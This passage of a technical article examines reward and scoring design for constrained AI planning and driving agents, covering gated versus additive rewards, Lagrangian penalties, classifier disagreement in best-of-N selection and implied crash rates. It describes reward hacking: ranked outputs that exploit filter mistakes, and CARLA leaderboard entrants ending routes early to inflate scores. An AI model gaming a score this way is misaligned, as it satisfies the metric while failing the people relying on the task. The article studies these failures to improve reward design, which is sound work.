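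Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For each prompt, they sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. They used a different classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to label answers as unsafe. That classifier can also make mistakes, so the rates below measure disagreement between the two classifiers rather than actual harm.

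When a reward model called Beaver ranked the answers, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1 per cent at $N=1$ to 13.4 per cent at $N=256$. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8 per cent. The answers, the filter and the safety labels were identical, so the difference came from the ranking alone. With both models, the filter had left only unsafe answers in 1.6 per cent of cases. In another 11.7 per cent of cases with Beaver and 5.3 per cent with Skywork, safe answers had also passed the filter, but an unsafe one outscored all of them.

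More candidates therefore don't necessarily mean more missed violations. For a travel planner, that would depend on whether the trips that wrongly pass the checks also tend to look unusually attractive. This seems likely for some faults, since a hotel with an outdated price looks like a bargain and a plan that underestimates travel times can fit in more sights.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a selection rule that limits how much the final choice can concentrate on the top-scoring answers. The rule guarantees an upper bound on the share of unsafe answers, and that bound doesn't grow with $N$. It reduced the problem when Beaver ranked the answers. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for simply taking the top answer, because Skywork's ranking happened to favour safe answers and the rule followed that ranking less closely.

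Their theory covers only independently sampled candidates. Evolutionary search uses earlier scores to guide new candidates, so it might find and exploit a checker's mistakes faster than best-of-N does. Wachi and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. Mind Evolution's success on TravelPlanner doesn't rule it out, because its checker applied the same rules as the benchmark and had no such mistakes.

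## Training on additive and gated rewards

Training changes the planning agent itself, whereas search only selects among its plans. If a plan can score well despite a fault, the trained agent can repeat that fault in plans for people whose requests were not used in training.

In reinforcement learning, the agent writes several plans for a request and a program scores them. An update to the model then makes the choices behind the high-scoring plans more likely and those behind the low-scoring ones less likely. *TourPlanner* and *Behavior2Trip* both compare each plan with others that the agent wrote for the same request. If plan $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

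$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and the update favours plans with a positive advantage.

Suppose an agent writes plans A (feasible but dull), B (over budget) and C (invented hotel) for the Omaha group. Their additive scores are 5, 7.5 and 6, which give advantages of −1.14, 1.30 and −0.16. The update therefore moves the agent towards overspending. If a gate sets the scores of violating plans to zero, the scores become 5, 0 and 0, the advantages become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and the update favours plan A.

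Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. The size of the penalties matters only relative to the differences in preference. The formula also gives no signal when all the plans in a group earn the same reward, as would have happened with the gated reward if the agent had written only plans B and C.

### TourPlanner's ablation

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. TourPlanner's ablation compares an additive reward with a gated one on the same travel task.

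The requests come from *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with nearly 4,000 real itineraries for 40 Chinese cities. In TourPlanner, four to six language-model agents with different priorities, such as culture or cost, propose and rate plans for each day, and the system merges the best into one itinerary. A second model, the only one trained with reinforcement learning, then refines that itinerary.

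The hard reward is the sum of a feasibility score and a rationality score, each from 0 to 1. Feasibility averages two checks: whether everything in the plan exists in the database and whether the details are complete. Rationality averages four checks, which cover repeated restaurants, repeated attractions, the length of visits and opening hours. The soft reward is the sum of scores for budget use, route efficiency and the user's preferences, and ranges from −1 to 3.

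| Itineraries | All feasibility rules met (%) | All rationality rules met (%) | Route ratio | Passed overall (%) | Matched or beat the human plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 100 | 89.4 | 2.21 | 55.4 | 24.1 |
| Refined without training | 93.4 | 81.3 | 2.59 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
| Refined, additive reward | 99.1 | 67.9 | 1.91 | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| Refined, gated reward | 100 | 88.7 | 2.15 | 56.1 | 30.2 |

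The route ratio is the plan's average distance between stops divided by the real itinerary's, so lower is better. To pass overall, a plan must meet every feasibility and rationality rule, and its total route must be at most 1.5 times as long as the real one. For the last column, a language model compared each plan with the human one.

Compared with refinement without training, training on the additive reward shortened the routes considerably and fixed most of the feasibility failures, but the share of plans that met every rationality rule fell by 13 points. The overall pass rate barely changed. About 70 per cent of the plans that met the rationality rules also passed overall, against 63 per cent with the gated reward, so the shorter routes were a real gain, but they didn't make up for the broken rules.

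The gated reward almost entirely prevented the rewriting from breaking rules, but the overall pass rate was only 0.7 points higher than for the unrefined plans. That is about five of the 703 test requests, which could easily be chance. The gain is clearer in the comparison with human plans, where the share rose from 24.1 to 30.2 per cent. Refinement without training had already raised it to 29.0, so most of that gain came from having a second model rewrite the plan.

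It is hard to say how far the result generalises, because the table doesn't show the spread across repeated training runs, and reinforcement learning runs can differ a good deal. The 21-point gap in rationality is too large for test-set noise to explain, but the 8.6-point gap in overall passes is less certain.

More importantly, the ablation tested only one additive reward, and its penalties were small. One broken rationality rule lowers the hard reward by 0.25, while the soft reward can vary by 4. Satisfying the dominance condition would require multiplying the hard reward by more than 16. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding the two rewards with equal weights, but it provides little evidence about additive rewards that weight the hard reward heavily enough to meet that condition.

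The reward also leaves out part of what the rationality pass rate measures. That rate covers meal prices, which have no term of their own in the reward, and the budget, which appears only in the soft reward. The budget score equals the share of the budget spent, up to the limit, and then falls at the same rate as spending exceeds it. Plan B, at 5 per cent over budget, would get 0.95, the same as a plan 5 per cent under, though only the plan under budget passes.

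### What the gate lets through

TourPlanner's gated reward is

$$R=R_{\text{hard}}+\alpha(\eta)\,R_{\text{soft}},\qquad \alpha(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-28(\eta-0.75)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the hard-constraint score, equal to half of $R_{\text{hard}}$. The factor $\alpha$ is the share of the soft reward that the plan keeps. It is about 0.001 at $\eta=0.5$, 0.5 at 0.75, 0.80 at 0.8 and 0.999 at 1.

With only six yes/no checks, $\eta$ moves in steps of 0.125, so a score of 0.8 can't actually occur. These are the values nearest the threshold:

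| Faults | $\eta$ | Share of soft reward kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.999 |
| One rationality rule broken | 0.875 | 0.971 |
| One feasibility check failed, or two rationality rules broken | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One feasibility check failed and one rationality rule broken | 0.625 | 0.029 |
| Both feasibility checks failed | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The gate adds little to the penalty for breaking a single rationality rule. For example, a plan that repeats a restaurant gets a hard reward of 1.75 and keeps 97 per cent of its soft reward. To outscore a faultless plan with a soft reward of 1.5 and a total of about 3.50, it needs a soft reward above 1.80 before gating. That is an advantage of 0.30, compared with 0.25 if the two rewards were simply added.

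If a plan includes an invented hotel but fails only the database check, it gets 1.5 from the hard reward and keeps half of its soft reward. Its total is therefore at most 3.0, with a perfect soft reward of 3. That can't beat the faultless plan in this example, though it could beat a faultless plan with a soft reward below 1. The gate makes masking less likely than the plain sum does, but doesn't rule it out.

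This makes the size of the ablation's effect a little puzzling. After training on the additive reward, the plans that failed on rationality broke only about 1.3 to 1.5 rules each on average (the figure depends on whether the pass rate covers five rules or six). Many must have broken just one, and the two rewards are most alike for those plans. The gate may have had its main effect earlier in training, on plans with several faults, but the published results don't show whether it did.

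A steeper gate centred nearer to 1 would be stricter. At $\eta=0.875$, a threshold of 0.95 with the same slope would let through 11 per cent of the soft reward instead of 97 per cent. However, the reward would then provide less guidance about quality for plans that are nearly compliant.

### A gate for format alone

Behavior2Trip also multiplies by a gate, but its gate checks something else. The agent infers a traveller's tastes from past clicks, favourites and bookings, then plans a trip. The reward for the plan is

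$$R_{\text{plan}}=R_{\text{format}}\,(R_{\text{CC}}+R_{\text{UPC}}),$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a plan with the right structure and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{CC}}$ scores commonsense rules and $R_{\text{UPC}}$ scores the user's preferences. A badly formatted plan earns nothing. Once the format is right, the other two scores are added, so a closer match to the traveller's tastes can compensate for an invented hotel. Despite the product, this is an additive reward for every violation that a traveller would notice.

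On the hardest tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way met 41.2 per cent of individual preference constraints, against 33.2 per cent for the same model after supervised training on example solutions. It met 59.4 per cent of commonsense rules, against 55.2 per cent for the supervised version. Both rates improved, so these results show no sign of a trade-off between them.

On the easy tasks, which involve a single preference, the trained model satisfied the preference in 27.9 per cent of plans but met every commonsense rule in only 7.3 per cent, so at least 73 per cent of the plans that satisfied the preference broke some commonsense rule. The additive reward does not seem to explain this, because the proportion was about the same after supervised training and higher still for GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

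The ablation in Behavior2Trip tests the separate deduction of 1 for any failed tool or memory call, but not the gate. Without the deduction, the share of requests that led to a finished plan fell from 96.5 to 86.7 per cent because the model got stuck in repetitive loops. The final pass rate fell from 4.75 to 4.32 per cent. Even a flat deduction was evidently enough to discourage these loops.

### Partial credit against all or nothing

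The safest reward against masking would be 1 for a plan that satisfies everything and 0 for any other, but an agent that never succeeds would get no learning signal. Wu, Sun and colleagues measured how much this matters on TravelPlanner in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026).

The experiment used models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 1,000 artificial requests and tested on 1,000 requests from the benchmark. One reward adds up all the pass measures, including the share of individual rules satisfied. A coarser one counts only full compliance with each class of rules and overall success. An all-or-nothing reward counts only overall success, and a staged reward starts with the full sum and moves to all-or-nothing as training proceeds. The table shows the percentage of plans that met every constraint.

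| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Full sum | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Full compliance by class | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| All or nothing | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The full-sum reward beat the all-or-nothing reward by 0.4 and 1.9 points for the two larger models but trailed it by 0.7 points for the smallest. The all-or-nothing reward was not the best for any model. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance and larger ones do best with the full sum.

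That reading may be too confident. With 1,000 test requests, chance could produce a two-point difference between equally good models, and the table doesn't show how much results vary across training runs. The staged reward's drop from first place at 3B to last at 7B is also strange if the advantage of partial credit changes smoothly with size. The evidence is firmer that every reward worked well. Even the worst roughly tripled the 7B model's success rate, and the all-or-nothing reward was close to the best throughout.

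It could work because the models had already learned from 1,198 successful examples. If an agent succeeds 6.9 per cent of the time on every request, a group of eight plans has a 44 per cent chance of including a success. At a success rate of 19.7 per cent, the chance is 83 per cent. Before seeing the examples, the 7B model succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and fewer than one group in a hundred would have contained a successful plan to learn from. The difficulty of the requests matters for the same reason. A 3B model trained only on hard requests reached 25.9 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for one trained on a mixture of difficulties.

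Reinforcement learning on the full sum lowered the 7B model's average on seven sets of general-knowledge questions from 41.9 per cent to 36.7 per cent. With the coarser reward, the model averaged 42.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues suspect that the detailed reward made the model specialise too much in TravelPlanner. The all-or-nothing reward also lowered the average, to 38.7 per cent, so detail can't be the whole explanation.

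None of these rewards has a preference term. Partial credit for keeping seven rules out of eight is harmless when no other term can offset the broken rule, so the results don't show that a graded reward would be safe once preference is added. The training score in TRIP-Bench is a compromise that gives zero for any breach of basic feasibility and partial credit for the rest.

### Weights that change during training

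All the rewards so far fix the exchange rate before training starts. Lagrangian training instead sets a limit on violations and lets the penalty weight adjust until the agent meets it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents it as often the most practical way to train an agent under constraints. The agent maximises

$$\bar R-\lambda(\bar V-d),$$

where $\bar R$ is its average preference score, $\bar V$ its average violation and $d$ the limit. After each round, the program updates the weight:

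$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_t+a(\bar V_t-d)\bigr).$$

The weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. The step size $a$ sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 violations per plan, the step size is 12 and the weight starts at 2. In the first round, 30 per cent of plans are over budget, so the weight becomes 2 + 12 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 5. Plan B's score drops from 7.5 to 4.5, below plan A's 5, and the agent learns to avoid overspending. In the second round, only 2 per cent of plans are over budget, and the weight falls to 5 + 12 × (0.02 − 0.05) = 4.64. Plan B now scores 4.86, still below plan A.

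Another round at 2 per cent would bring the weight to 4.28. Plan B would then score 5.22, and the agent would start overspending again. This oscillation is a known weakness of the method. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the quantity used to choose the weight, which is linear in $\lambda$ for a fixed agent. The exact optimum is therefore always at one end of the permitted range, zero when violations are below the limit and the maximum when they are above it, even with perfect measurements of violations. The paper proposes a curved function that makes the weight respond smoothly.

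Using an adaptive weight avoids the need to choose a fixed one but introduces other choices. *OSIL* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive weights on a simulated robot task, trying five settings from 0.0001 to 0.1. The adaptive version consistently learned safer behaviour, but its results still depended on the setting. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also raises the weight when estimated cost passes a limit, but treats it as a flexible control on the balance between performance and safety and does not claim that it is the exact multiplier for a fixed constraint.

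### Why the scale matters

A workable penalty weight depends on the units of preference and violation. To put plan A ahead of plan B, the weight must exceed 4.5 if the evaluator rates preference from 0 to 10, and 45 if the evaluator rates it from 0 to 100. In tests on a grid world, a simple simulated environment, Wolf and colleagues found their squared-penalty method robust to the choice of weight, so a rough estimate may sometimes be enough.

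An adaptive weight would eventually reach 45 by itself. Starting from 2, with 30 per cent of plans over budget, it would rise by 3 a round and take 15 rounds to make plan B unattractive. But the step size also depends on the scale of the preference score, so a designer who rescales the score has to rescale the step size as well.

Setting a very large weight from the start avoids the wait, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty coefficients can amplify the noise in each update and make the agent overly conservative. A travel planner might then learn to propose very cheap trips with hardly anything in them, since these rarely break a rule.

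*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot models, reduces the dependence on scale by computing separate advantages for reward and cost before it combines them:

$$\hat A_i=\hat A_i^{\,r}-\eta\,\hat A_i^{\,c}.$$

Here $\eta$ is an adaptive weight, unrelated to the score in TourPlanner's gate. If plans B and C have one violation each, plan A scores higher than plan B when $\eta$ exceeds about 1.05. This threshold is the same whether the evaluator rates preference out of 10 or 100.

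Separate scaling has the side effect of making the penalty depend on how common violations are. If four plans in a group of eight contain one violation each, each of those four has a cost advantage of 1. If only one plan does, its cost advantage is 2.65, so the same fault leads to a much stronger correction. That may be useful when a plan is missing a hotel, but less so when the checker has flagged a violation by mistake.

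### Constraints or fixed penalties

*Position* (2025) argues that deep learning researchers should adopt constraints rather than fixed penalties, because a fixed penalty turns a requirement into a trade-off. If the requirement is non-negotiable, the designer should state the limit and use a method meant to enforce it, such as Lagrangian training.

The paper accepts the objection that some goals, such as soft preferences and proxies for quantities nobody can measure directly, have no natural limit, and it confines its argument to real requirements. In travel planning, these would include limits on budget and rules about pets, but not the pace of the trip.

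Other objections are practical. Fixed penalties fit into standard training software and work well enough in many applications, whereas constrained training can oscillate or diverge, partly because the program has to estimate violations from small batches of data. The paper also concedes these points, but argues that convenience alone doesn't justify softening a requirement that nobody would knowingly trade away.

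An agent trained under a constraint can satisfy it on the training data and violate it on new requests. Penalties seem to have the same weakness. Neither method can guarantee how the agent will plan for a city that wasn't in its training data.

The case for constraints is weaker if the constraint applies only to averages, as it does in Lagrangian training. A rule of at most one violation per plan would select the compromise plan K, which has a preference score of 6 and which no penalty weight would select. But an agent limited to an average of one violation could give half its users plan J (score 5, no violations) and half plan L (score 9, two violations). This would raise the average preference score to 7, but half the users would get a plan that breaks the per-plan rule. A limit on the average may be suitable for repeated restaurants, but it is much less suitable for missing hotels.

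### Requirements that allow no violations

When even one violation is too many, the limit $d$ is zero. Average violation can't be negative, so the update rule can never lower the weight, even if the agent stops violating the constraint. In the budget example, the weight would rise from 2 to 5.6 and then to 5.84. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that this makes the results very sensitive to the starting weight. A small starting weight can permit unsafe behaviour, and a large one can leave the agent permanently overcautious.

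Their alternative uses no penalty weight. At each update, the program works out the largest reduction in violations that a small change to the agent could achieve, and requires the update to achieve 75 per cent of it. Within that requirement, it improves the reward. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable violation and the best reward compatible with it.

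The tests covered seven simulated robot tasks, with five training runs per task, and compared the method with ten existing methods set to a limit of zero. Safety is the share of attempts at a task with no violations. "Safe reward" is the average reward when any attempt with a violation counts as zero, which is a feasibility gate used for evaluation. The table gives the results for two tasks. CPO is a method that works only on reducing violations whenever it can't meet the limit.

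| Method | Circle task: safe reward | Circle task: safety (%) | Goal task: safe reward | Goal task: safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99 | 1.6 | 68 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 | 86 | 1.3 | 47 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 81 | 0.09 | 79 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99 | −1.3 | 86 |

The circle task uses a simulated car, and the goal task uses a simple point robot. On the goal task, one of the two Lagrangian methods earned a reasonable reward but broke a rule in more than half its runs, while the other was safer but earned almost no reward. CPO was safer still, but its reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues' method offered the most useful compromise between reward and safety, though it broke a rule in a third of its runs on the goal task. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

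The negative figures also show a flaw in this kind of gate, since setting a failed run to zero punishes it only if successful runs earn more than zero. On another task, CPO's average reward was −1.6 but its safe reward was −1.2, so the gate improved its score. TourPlanner's soft reward can also be negative, and a gate that shrinks a negative reward raises the score of the plan it was meant to penalise.

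When Wagner and colleagues relaxed the limit to an average cost of 15 per run, the other methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and their safety fell.

These robots incur penalties by moving, whereas a travel planner's rules are easier to check before anyone acts on the plan. That difference favours combining training with a separate check on each plan. Wagner and colleagues recommend pairing even their own method with safeguards at the time of use. For an itinerary, the safeguard can be a program that looks up every hotel and adds up the prices, and training then determines how often that program has to reject a plan.

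## Checking what trade-off a weight implies

An evaluator can judge a penalty weight more easily by converting it into a violation rate and asking whether travellers would accept that rate in return for better trips. It is hard to tell whether a weight of 12, for example, is too low from the number alone.

Suppose one system has a mean preference score of $R_1$ and commits $p$ violations per plan, while a rival has a mean of $R_0$ and commits none. The two tie when $R_1-\lambda p=R_0$, so

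$$p=\frac{R_1-R_0}{\lambda}.$$

The indifference rate is the number of violations per plan at which the two systems score equally. It equals the difference between their mean preference scores divided by the weight. If no plan contains more than one violation, it is also the share of plans with a violation. Systems Y and X have means of 9 and 5, so with a weight of 12 the rate is 4/12, or one plan in three. Y, the system with violations, ranks first whenever its violation rate is lower than that.

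The designer can then ask the people who would have to live with the trade-off whether they would accept it. A travel agency would almost certainly reject a planner whose trips average 9 instead of 5 if 30 in every 100 customers arrived to find that their hotel didn't exist, so a weight of 12 is too low for missing hotels. If the fault were a second dinner at the same restaurant, many agencies would accept the trade-off, and 12 may even be too high.

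To revise the weight, the designer picks the highest acceptable violation rate and divides the preference gap by it. Accepting a repeated restaurant in half of all plans gives a weight of 4/0.5 = 8, and accepting a missing hotel in one plan in a hundred gives 4/0.01 = 400. The weights of 3, 2 and 2 in the Colorado example are far too small. Their indifference rates are 133, 200 and 200 per cent, so a system averaging 9 would score higher than one averaging 5 even if every one of its plans contained a violation.

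The violation rate that a preference lead can offset depends on the size of the lead as well as the weight. At a weight of 40, a lead of one preference point offsets violations in 2.5 per cent of plans, a lead of four points offsets 10 per cent, and the largest possible lead of ten points offsets 25 per cent. A designer who wants to keep the rate at or below 10 per cent for every possible lead needs a weight of at least 100.

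A feasibility gate also has an indifference rate. If violating plans score zero and the rest score 9, the system averages $9(1-p)$, which equals 5 when $p$ is 44 per cent. The gate is more lenient here than a penalty of 12 when averages are compared.

### The crash rates implied by driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of check on rewards used to train driving programs. They reviewed 19 publications, examined ten in detail and could do the calculation for nine.

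For each reward they estimated the total, $G$, for three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Driving and staying parked have the same expected total when the chance of a crash is

$$q=\frac{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

The numerator is what the car gains by making the trip safely, and the denominator is how much worse a crash scores than a safe trip. (Knox and colleagues use the chance of success, $1-q$.) The table shows three of the rewards.

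| Task | Crash | Parked | Success | Crash rate at the tie | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,341.9 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% | 1.02 km |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% | 0.11 km |
| Driving in a simulated town (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 200% | none |

For the crowd task, a rate of 3.8 per cent means about 25 safe trips for every crash. Each trip is 40 metres long, and the trip with the crash adds half a length, so the car covers about 1.02 km per crash. (The paper prints −515.71 as the total for the crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its final distance matches the full formula.)

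The third reward comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives one point per metre and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane. A car that drives 500 metres and crashes scores 501 points more than a parked one, so driving beats parking at any crash rate. Seven of the nine rewards had this fault. Knox and colleagues say that one of the seven, which came from a racing video game, should not be held to road-safety standards.

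They compared the results with police-reported collisions among American drivers. As a very low safety standard, they estimated the collision rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under the strictest, the one for crowds, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

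The exact distances depend on assumptions. A parked car in the crowd task loses 120 points because Knox and colleagues count a 120-second time limit against it. With a 60-second limit, the tie would come at 3.2 km per crash instead of 1.02 km. Police reports also miss many minor bumps, while the simulator penalises contact at about 5 km/h. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the 2,000-fold gap.

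A likely reason the penalties are low is how researchers chose them. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program learned to drive acceptably, which favours weights that make learning easy. If a program still drives poorly, a heavy penalty can teach it that its best option is not to move, so it may never gather the experience it needs. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they would keep the true weight fixed and use a lower one only as a temporary training aid, raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

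They also suggest setting the weight by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and regulators use such figures to weigh costs against small risks of death. For the Omaha group, suppose one more preference point is worth $300 and emergency lodging for seven people and their pets costs $6,000. The weight for a missing hotel would then be 20. With a lead of four points, the indifference rate is 20 per cent. Few travellers would accept that rate, so the $6,000 probably leaves out much of the harm.

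The nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020 and reflect research practice in those years. Since then, the organisers of a driving competition have had to change a score because entrants found that stopping earned a higher score than driving. Some researchers have also begun to test rankings over many weights or to publish violation rates beside the total.

### Multiplying by penalties: the CARLA leaderboard

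The competition is the CARLA leaderboard, which ranks driving programs on routes in the simulator. Its score multiplies where the composite fitness score subtracts. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the score for one route as

$$\text{driving score}=R\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where $R$ is here the percentage of the route that the car completes, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $p_j$ is the factor for that type. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

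Suppose a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route, and its score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision. It scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 after one kilometre, 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 after two, and 3.9 after five. Finishing the route scores 0.6, so the car gets about twelve times as many points for stopping after two kilometres.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) worked out the general rule in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. If infractions multiply the score by $I$ for each kilometre driven, the score is highest when the car stops after $-1/\ln I$ kilometres. Their own program had an $I$ of about 0.43, so it would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km of a route of about 10.3 km. On a route of that length, stopping early gives the best score whenever $I$ is below 0.907. If all the infractions are collisions with vehicles, this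 means more than about two collisions per route.

They tested the rule on the 20 official validation routes. When their program kept driving, it completed 69 per cent of the distance on average and scored 0.96 out of 100. When the same program stopped after about a kilometre, it completed 11 per cent and scored 5.10, about five times as high, although it drove no better.

CARLA confirmed that participants had already learned to end their routes early, and said that this went against the spirit of the contest. None of the leading entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed more than 18.1 per cent of the distance, though a car can also fall short because it gets stuck. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the highest score under version 2.0 was only 6.8.

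In March 2025 the organisers changed the formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new version as

$$\text{driving score}=\frac{R}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

with a coefficient $c_j$ of 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The car in the example now scores 10/1.7 = 5.9 after one kilometre, 8.3 after two, 11.1 after five and 100/8 = 12.5 at the end. Driving on always pays if infractions come at a steady rate.

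But infractions don't always come at a steady rate. Suppose the first half of a route is easy and the second half leads through a busy town. A car that stops halfway with a clean record scores 50. If it finishes the route but hits two vehicles, it scores 100/2.4 = 41.7. A program that can detect a hard stretch ahead may therefore still gain by stopping, even though the organisers expected the change to end this practice.

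The new formula also deducts fewer points for each further collision. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle loses 41 points and the tenth loses 1.2, so a program that already drives badly gains almost nothing by avoiding one more. With a subtracted penalty, every collision would lower the score by the same amount.

Suppose a car has completed 80 per cent of its route without a fault, and a crowded crossing is the only danger left. Under both the old formula and the new one, it scores 80 if it stops, 100 if it continues without hitting anyone, and 50 if it hits a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting someone is $q$, the expected score for continuing is $100-50q$, which equals 80 when $q$ is 40 per cent. The indifference rate is therefore 40 per cent under both formulas, and a program that maximised the score would drive through the crossing at any lower risk.

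Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different correction that multiplies route completion by $I$, the penalty per kilometre, instead of the accumulated penalty. The score then rises in proportion to the distance driven. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalised score for long routes because the version 2.0 score can fall as a car completes more of the route. It keeps the official score for two other benchmarks. With the normalised score, however, a serious event lowers the score less on a longer route. A car that hits one pedestrian on a completed 10 km route would score 93 with the original factors, compared with 50 under version 2.0. In their own tests, Zimmerlin and colleagues made every factor five times as harsh, which lowers the 93 to 79.

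### Ranking across a range of weights

When evaluators can't agree on one weight, they can try many and see how much the ranking depends on the choice. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) do this in *SafeOR-Gym* for eight reinforcement-learning algorithms on industrial problems such as running power stations and managing stock. They object to a single combined figure because it can hide the trade-off between reward and violations.

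For each problem, they first drop every algorithm that another one beats on both measures. They then rescale reward and violation to run from 0 to 1 and compute

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C$$

for 101 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, where $\tilde R$ is the rescaled reward and $\tilde C$ the rescaled violation. The algorithm that comes first over the largest part of the range counts as the best performer. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty weight during training, survived the first step in seven of eight test settings and was the best performer in three, more than any other algorithm. It kept violations within the permitted budget in five.

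The sweep covers some attitudes to safety more than others. Dividing the formula by $\alpha$ gives a score with a penalty weight of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 9 at $\alpha=0.1$, 1 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.11 at $\alpha=0.9$. Half of the range therefore covers weights below 1, and an algorithm can lead over most of the sweep without leading at any weight a safety engineer would consider.

Ramanujam and colleagues also warn that the rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so let high-reward methods lead over more of the range. Suppose algorithm P earns a reward of 60 with no violations, and algorithm Q earns 100 with 50 violations. If they are the only two, rescaling gives P zero on both measures and Q one on both, so they tie at $\alpha=0.5$. They would also tie there if Q had 5 violations, or 5,000.

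If a much worse third algorithm, with a reward of 50 and 1,000 violations, is added and the evaluator rescales across all three, Q's 50 violations become 0.05 and P's reward becomes 0.2. Q then wins at 95 of the 101 values of $\alpha$ instead of 50, even though neither P nor Q has changed. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance, for example by counting one violation per plan as one unit whichever systems take part.

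For two systems, a sweep reduces to the weight at which their ranking reverses, which is 40 for X and Y. Publishing that weight lets readers decide how heavily to penalise the fault and see which system then ranks higher.

Evaluators can also report the violation rate alongside the total score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, train groups of simulated agents to reach targets without hitting obstacles or each other. Their training score adds the task cost and the collision penalty. They separately report the share of 100 test runs with any violation, and plot cost against violations for each algorithm.

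The second figure matters because the total lets good performance on one measure offset failures on another. In one family of tasks, an agent's penalty at each step is its distance from its target, plus 10 if it collides. Staying 0.1 units closer to the target for 100 steps therefore offsets one step of collision, and a reader with only the total couldn't tell an agent that did both from one that did neither.

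Wang and colleagues also varied their method's target for the task cost. Setting it below the value that the method computes raised violations sharply and lowered cost only slightly, while setting it above that value lowered violations and raised cost. A combined score would have reduced each setting to one number and hidden how little the lower target reduced cost relative to the violations it added.

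The violation rate counts a run with one brief collision the same as a run with constant collisions, so it is best reported with a count of violations or a measure of their size. Its precision also depends on the number of test runs. An agent with no violations in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### An audit for a composite score

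Anyone with a system's published results can check a composite score in four steps. Suppose a new planner, system Z, averages 9 for preference, while the violation-free system X averages 5.

The first step is to state the ranges. Preference runs from 0 to 10, the gap between the two systems is 4, and violations are whole numbers. The audit can't continue if the publisher of a score doesn't give the units of each violation and the possible range of preference.

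The next step is to compute the indifference rate for each class and compare it with a rate users would accept. If the published weights imply a higher rate, the weights need replacing. The table uses the acceptable rates given earlier for hotels and restaurants, and a rate of 10 per cent for budgets.

| Violation | Acceptable rate | Weight at a gap of 4 | Z's rate | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
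| Missing hotel (environment) | 1% | 400 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Repeated restaurant (commonsense) | 50% | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Over budget (hard constraint) | 10% | 40 | 5% | 2.0 |

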